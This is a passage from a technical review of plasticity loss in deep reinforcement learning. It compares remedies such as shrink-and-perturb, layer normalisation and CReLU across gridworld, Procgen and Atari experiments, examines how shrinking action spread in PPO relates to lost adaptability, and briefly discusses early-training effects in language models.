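where θ₀ is the network's starting weights and α sets the strength. The term with ‖θ‖² pulls every weight towards zero. The term with ‖θ − θ₀‖², called regenerative regularisation, pulls each weight back to where it began. The difference matters for dead units, which receive no gradient from the data, so only the penalty moves their weights. Scaling all of a dead unit's incoming weights towards zero leaves it dead on the same inputs, because a negative signal stays negative when it shrinks. A pull towards the starting weights can bring it back to a state in which it was active.

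The other remedies work as follows:

- Layer normalisation rescales the signals within each layer before they reach the ReLU units.
- ReDo checks the hidden units every ten epochs and gives new weights to those whose activity is below a threshold.
- Final-layer resets give new weights to the output layers of the policy and the value function at the start of each round.
- CReLU replaces each unit's output max(0, z) with the pair max(0, z) and max(0, −z), so one of them is active whenever the signal z isn't zero.
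- Plasticity injection adds a new output layer and subtracts an identical copy, so the network's output doesn't change at first. Only the added layer then trains.

CReLU had earlier helped agents with replay buffers. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow agents on a rotation of Atari games, switching games every 20 million frames. The agents learned more slowly each time they returned to a game, and in some games they eventually stopped improving. In Alien, the training loss stayed large, but fewer and fewer units were active and the gradients shrank. This suggested using a type of unit that couldn't become inactive, such as CReLU.

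Juliani and Ash didn't give CReLU or plasticity injection the best conditions. To keep the size of each layer's output the same, they halved the number of parameters in the layers with CReLU. They applied plasticity injection only to the output layers, where the old weights, the added weights and the subtracted copy simply sum to another linear layer:

w_old·x + w_a·x − w_b·x = (w_old + w_a − w_b)·x

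The added weights w_a receive the same gradient the old weights would have received, so there was little reason to expect the layer to learn anything it couldn't learn before. Injection might have more effect in a network with several layers after the added weights.

### Results on training and unseen levels

The table compares each method with the reset agent in the gridworld after ten rounds. Each figure is a t-value, which is the difference between the two averages divided by an estimate of its random error. Positive figures mean that the method did better than the reset agent, and figures beyond about ±2.3 are significant at the 5% level. (Juliani and Ash use the opposite sign.)

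| Method | Shuffled pixels, training | Shuffled pixels, unseen | Added levels, training | Added levels, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | −2.52 | −3.00 | +0.93 | −1.23 |
| Final-layer reset | −2.44 | −2.45 | +1.30 | −1.46 |
| Plasticity injection | −6.21 | −3.60 | +0.72 | −1.82 |
| CReLU | −10.48 | −6.98 | +2.25 | −0.89 |
| Layer normalisation | −0.79 | −6.96 | +4.10 | −0.44 |
| Penalty towards zero | +0.08 | −3.01 | +2.25 | +0.51 |
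| Penalty towards starting weights | −0.13 | −0.01 | +2.88 | −0.33 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | +0.09 | −0.91 | +2.48 | +1.02 |
| Soft shrink-and-perturb | −0.47 | −2.18 | +1.79 | +0.53 |
| Soft shrink-and-perturb with layer normalisation | +0.21 | −0.24 | +3.68 | +1.79 |

When the pixels were shuffled, agents with layer normalisation or the penalty towards zero kept up with the reset agent in training but scored much lower than it on unseen levels. Training scores alone would have hidden this problem. Agents with shrink-and-perturb or the penalty towards the starting weights kept up on both training and unseen levels. Agents with layer normalisation also kept up on unseen levels when either soft shrink-and-perturb or the penalty towards the starting weights was added.

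Part of the deficit for layer normalisation may come from how the scores are calculated. Each score is a change since the first round, so a method that does well from the start has less room to improve. If the reset agent went from 5 points to 6 and a normalised agent stayed at 8, the normalised agent would count as worse even though it was ahead. Layer normalisation often improves learning when the data don't change, so this could well have happened. The problem doesn't affect the comparison between the warm-started and reset agents, because the two are the same until the first round ends.

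Adding levels in stages is closer to the situation that Igl and colleagues describe, and there the remedies mostly helped in training. Four of those in the table did significantly better than the reset agent, and CReLU and the penalty towards zero narrowly missed significance. On unseen levels, no method differed significantly from the reset agent. The best, soft shrink-and-perturb combined with layer normalisation, had a p-value of 0.11. The remedies may still be useful, since matching an agent that starts afresh each round is already an achievement, but the warm-started agent wasn't significantly behind the reset agent either.

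When levels were replaced, the warm-started agent was again slightly behind, but not significantly (p = 0.47 in training and 0.40 on unseen levels). Only two results were significant, and both involved layer normalisation. Combining it with soft shrink-and-perturb beat the reset agent on unseen levels (p = 0.047), and combining it with the penalty towards the starting weights beat the reset agent in training (p = 0.015). The gridworld tests include 66 comparisons, and about three would be significant by chance if no method made any difference, so a p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence.

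Juliani and Ash didn't include ReDo in these tests. They report that it helped less than the other methods that act on the weights, and did worse than the plain warm start when levels were added. They also chose the strength of each remedy using the shuffled-pixel condition, which gives the methods an advantage there, so the other two conditions are a fairer test.

The results were similar in CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent used a convolutional network to process images, and each round lasted 5,000 iterations. The warm-started agent fell behind the reset agent under all three kinds of change. Final-layer resets, CReLU and plasticity injection didn't fully close the gap, while layer normalisation, the penalty for moving away from the starting weights and soft shrink-and-perturb worked best. The methods ranked similarly in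 two more Procgen games, Jumper and Fruitbot. These experiments suggest that the findings extend beyond the gridworld, although the significance tests cover only that environment.

The failure of final-layer resets fits the legacy-feature hypothesis, because these resets keep the learned representation, whereas the successful methods change every layer. Resetting the final layer did help SPR on Atari, but SPR could relearn that layer from its replay buffer, and nobody tested it on unseen levels.

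Juliani and Ash recommend combining soft shrink-and-perturb with layer normalisation. This agrees with what Lyle and colleagues later found, that networks with normalisation still need something to stop their weights from growing. But the right combination may depend on the algorithm, since Bordne and Biedenkapp found that layer normalisation made full resets less effective in SAC agents with noisy observations.

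### Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the data change because of the agent's own behaviour. The agent sees only the room it is in and has to find keys, open doors and avoid obstacles to reach other rooms. It therefore sees a wider range of inputs as it gets better at exploring, much as it does when an experimenter adds levels.

Juliani and Ash trained agents with Random Network Distillation, which gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, because rewards in the game are rare. Over 20 runs, agents that also used soft shrink-and-perturb or the penalty towards the starting weights earned more reward than the standard agent. They didn't test the other remedies because of the computation required.

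The reported strength of soft shrink-and-perturb, β = 0.00000001, seems too small to explain the improvement. A million updates would shrink a weight by only 1%. In single-precision arithmetic, which most neural networks use, 1 − β rounds to exactly 1, so the weights wouldn't shrink at all. Either the figure is a misprint or something else caused the improvement. The result for the penalty that pulls weights towards their starting values doesn't have this problem.

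This experiment has the right kind of change, which comes from the agents' own learning, but it can't measure generalisation because the agents were trained and scored on the same game. The gridworld and CoinRun experiments measure generalisation but impose the changes from outside. Testing these remedies on Procgen, with all the training levels available from the start, would measure generalisation when the changes come from the agents' own learning.

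### Weight size and dead units as predictors

Juliani and Ash also looked for properties of the network that could predict which agents would do badly. They recorded the size of the weights, the number of dead units, the size of the gradients, how much the weights changed between updates, and how random the policy was (its entropy). They compared these with the agents' scores at the end of the ten gridworld rounds. Agents with larger weights or more dead units tended to score lower, both in training and on unseen levels.

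Neither gradient size nor the amount of weight change correlated significantly with the scores. Abbas and colleagues had seen both shrink as their Atari agents stopped learning, so the warning signs may differ between agents with and without replay buffers.

Because large weights and dead units tend to occur together, Juliani and Ash also fitted a regression with all five measurements at once. Larger weights still went with lower training scores (p = 0.004), but dead units were not a significant predictor (p = 0.93). On unseen levels, more dead units went with lower scores (p = 0.003), while weight size was no longer significant (p = 0.15) and its estimated effect was slightly positive. Juliani and Ash describe dead units as the only significant predictor for unseen levels, although weight change is also just significant in their table (p = 0.044).

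The regressions use 27 data points, each an average over five runs. That is a small number for five related measurements, and the points aren't independent, since the same remedies appear under all three kinds of change.

These correlations can't establish a cause, as Juliani and Ash acknowledge. The more basic reason is that the agents received different remedies, several of which shrink the weights by design. If such a remedy works for some other reason, such as making the agent explore more, smaller weights will still go with higher scores. Juliani and Ash left layer normalisation and CReLU out of the analysis because these directly alter the quantities being measured, but this also excluded some methods that could have provided counterexamples.

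The results for ReDo are evidence against dead units as the main cause of the lower scores on unseen levels. ReDo acts directly on dead units, so if they were the main cause, it should have done especially well on those levels. Instead, it was the weakest of the methods that act on the weights. In the image experiments of Lee and colleagues, ReDo didn't improve accuracy on new pictures either. Dead units may be a symptom of whatever lowers the scores.

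### The spread of a policy's actions

Exploration is a plausible hidden cause, and a recent study of robot control tests it directly. An agent in a maze chooses from a short list of actions, but a robot has to choose a force or position for each joint from a continuous range. PPO usually handles this by drawing actions from a bell curve:

a = μ(s) + σξ

The network computes the average action μ(s) for state s, σ sets how widely the actions spread around μ(s), and ξ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. PPO normally adjusts σ during training, and σ often shrinks towards zero as the agent settles on a way of behaving.

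Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this shrinking is a major cause of plasticity loss, by which they mean a reduced ability to learn a changed task. The policy's gradient contains the factor

∇ log π(a|s) = (1/σ)·J(s)ᵀξ

where J(s) describes how the average action responds to changes in the weights. Halving σ therefore doubles the gradient. The sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient itself changes as the weights move, grows roughly as 1/σ², so it quadruples.

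A narrow bell curve is sensitive to small shifts. If the average moves by 0.1 towards an action one standard deviation (σ) above it, that action becomes 10% more likely when σ = 1, but 65% more likely when σ = 0.1. PPO's clipping normally removes any incentive to make an action more likely once its probability has risen by 20%, but it acts on the next calculation of the gradient and can't undo a step that was already too large. Stable training would need a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to σ², to a hundredth of its original value if σ falls to a tenth.

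Their theorem about the gradient makes the relationship a lower limit:

average gradient size ≥ C · (σ_old/σ²) · √(E[‖J(s)‖²])

Here σ_old is the spread when the agent collected the data. It is usually close to σ, which leaves a factor of 1/σ. The number C depends on the current weights, so the limit forces the gradient to grow only if C and the last factor don't shrink at the same time. When Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm, the quantities that determine C neither collapsed nor grew without limit. They had no practical way to estimate the corresponding numbers for sharpness, so they restored σ to its starting value every 500 iterations and measured the gradient and sharpness directly as σ fell again. Over 30 runs, the gradient grew slightly faster than 1/σ and the sharpness about as fast as 1/σ², as predicted.

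Another theorem is that, as σ approaches zero, the number of directions in which the loss is sharply curved can't exceed the number of action dimensions times the batch size. Other researchers have linked having few such directions to plasticity loss. For the robot arm, with seven joints and about 24,600 examples per batch, the limit is about 172,000. Many small policy networks have fewer weights than that, so the limit barely constrains them.

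The main experiments use Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk on ground whose friction changes every 2 million steps. Standard PPO collapses after about 4 million steps. Combining a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero with adjusted settings for the Adam optimiser prevents this. Grieco and colleagues repeated these runs with 100 seeds and found that σ collapsed along with the reward in standard PPO but stayed much higher with the penalty.

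They then controlled σ directly. When they gave standard PPO the same values of σ over time as the agent with the penalty, it earned about as much reward. In another run, they let σ shrink as it does in standard PPO but lowered the learning rate in proportion to σ². The agent no longer collapsed, but its reward levelled off at a little over 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. Oversized updates therefore seem to cause the collapse, but avoiding them isn't enough for the agent to adapt. Its actions may have been too similar to reveal better ways of walking, or the learning rate may have become too low.

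Grieco and colleagues conclude that the spread of the actions can fully explain why such remedies work. Their experiment shows that maintaining the spread is enough to get the same benefit in this task, but not that the weight penalty has no other effect. Training an agent with the penalty while letting σ shrink as in standard PPO would test that.

They also tested adaptation on the robot arm by locking one of its joints after training, then training the policy for another 500 iterations. Restoring σ to its initial value of 1 worked much better than leaving it alone or adding a bonus for random actions. On a real arm, the policy with σ restored scored 0.045 over 50 target positions, where a perfect score is 0.1, and the others scored about −0.01. The difference between these policies is statistically clear, but only one per method ran on the real arm, so the test gives little evidence of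 how much the results vary between training runs.

In the gridworld and CoinRun experiments, some of the benefit of the weight-based remedies could come from better exploration instead of better features. These agents have no σ, but smaller weights still make their choice among listed actions more random, as the shrink-and-perturb example showed. In the regressions of Juliani and Ash, the randomness of the policy wasn't a significant predictor of performance in training (p = 0.08) or on unseen levels (p = 0.22), but there were too few data points to rule this explanation out. Comparing the remedies while holding the policy's randomness equal would be a better test.

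Exploration can't explain every result on early training, since image classifiers don't explore and still suffer lasting damage. Grieco and colleagues measured how well agents learned a changed task, not how well they handled unseen levels. A wider spread of actions might also help on unseen levels by giving the agent more varied experience. Weltevrede and colleagues found that varied data improved generalisation in distilled policies.

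### Early updates in language models

Two studies of language models changed what happened early in training and then tested the models on held-out questions. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) rewarded a model for correct answers about videos, and it soon began to ignore the order of the frames. The share of its answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled rose from about 0.77 to 0.91 within a few updates. Penalising such answers for 50 updates lowered the share to 0.60 if the penalty began before this rise, but only to between 0.78 and 0.88 if it began well afterwards. But when the penalty applied from the first update, the share still rose to 0.89 before falling to 0.67, so the timing may matter less than the main comparison suggests, and the rise was at least partly reversible. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang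 and colleagues (2025) made 200 updates on one small batch before training a model on the rest of its data. Its mathematics scores never caught up with those of a normally trained model. The training method learned from pairs of better and worse answers instead of the model's own fresh attempts, so the experiment is closer to heavy priming with a replay buffer than to PPO.
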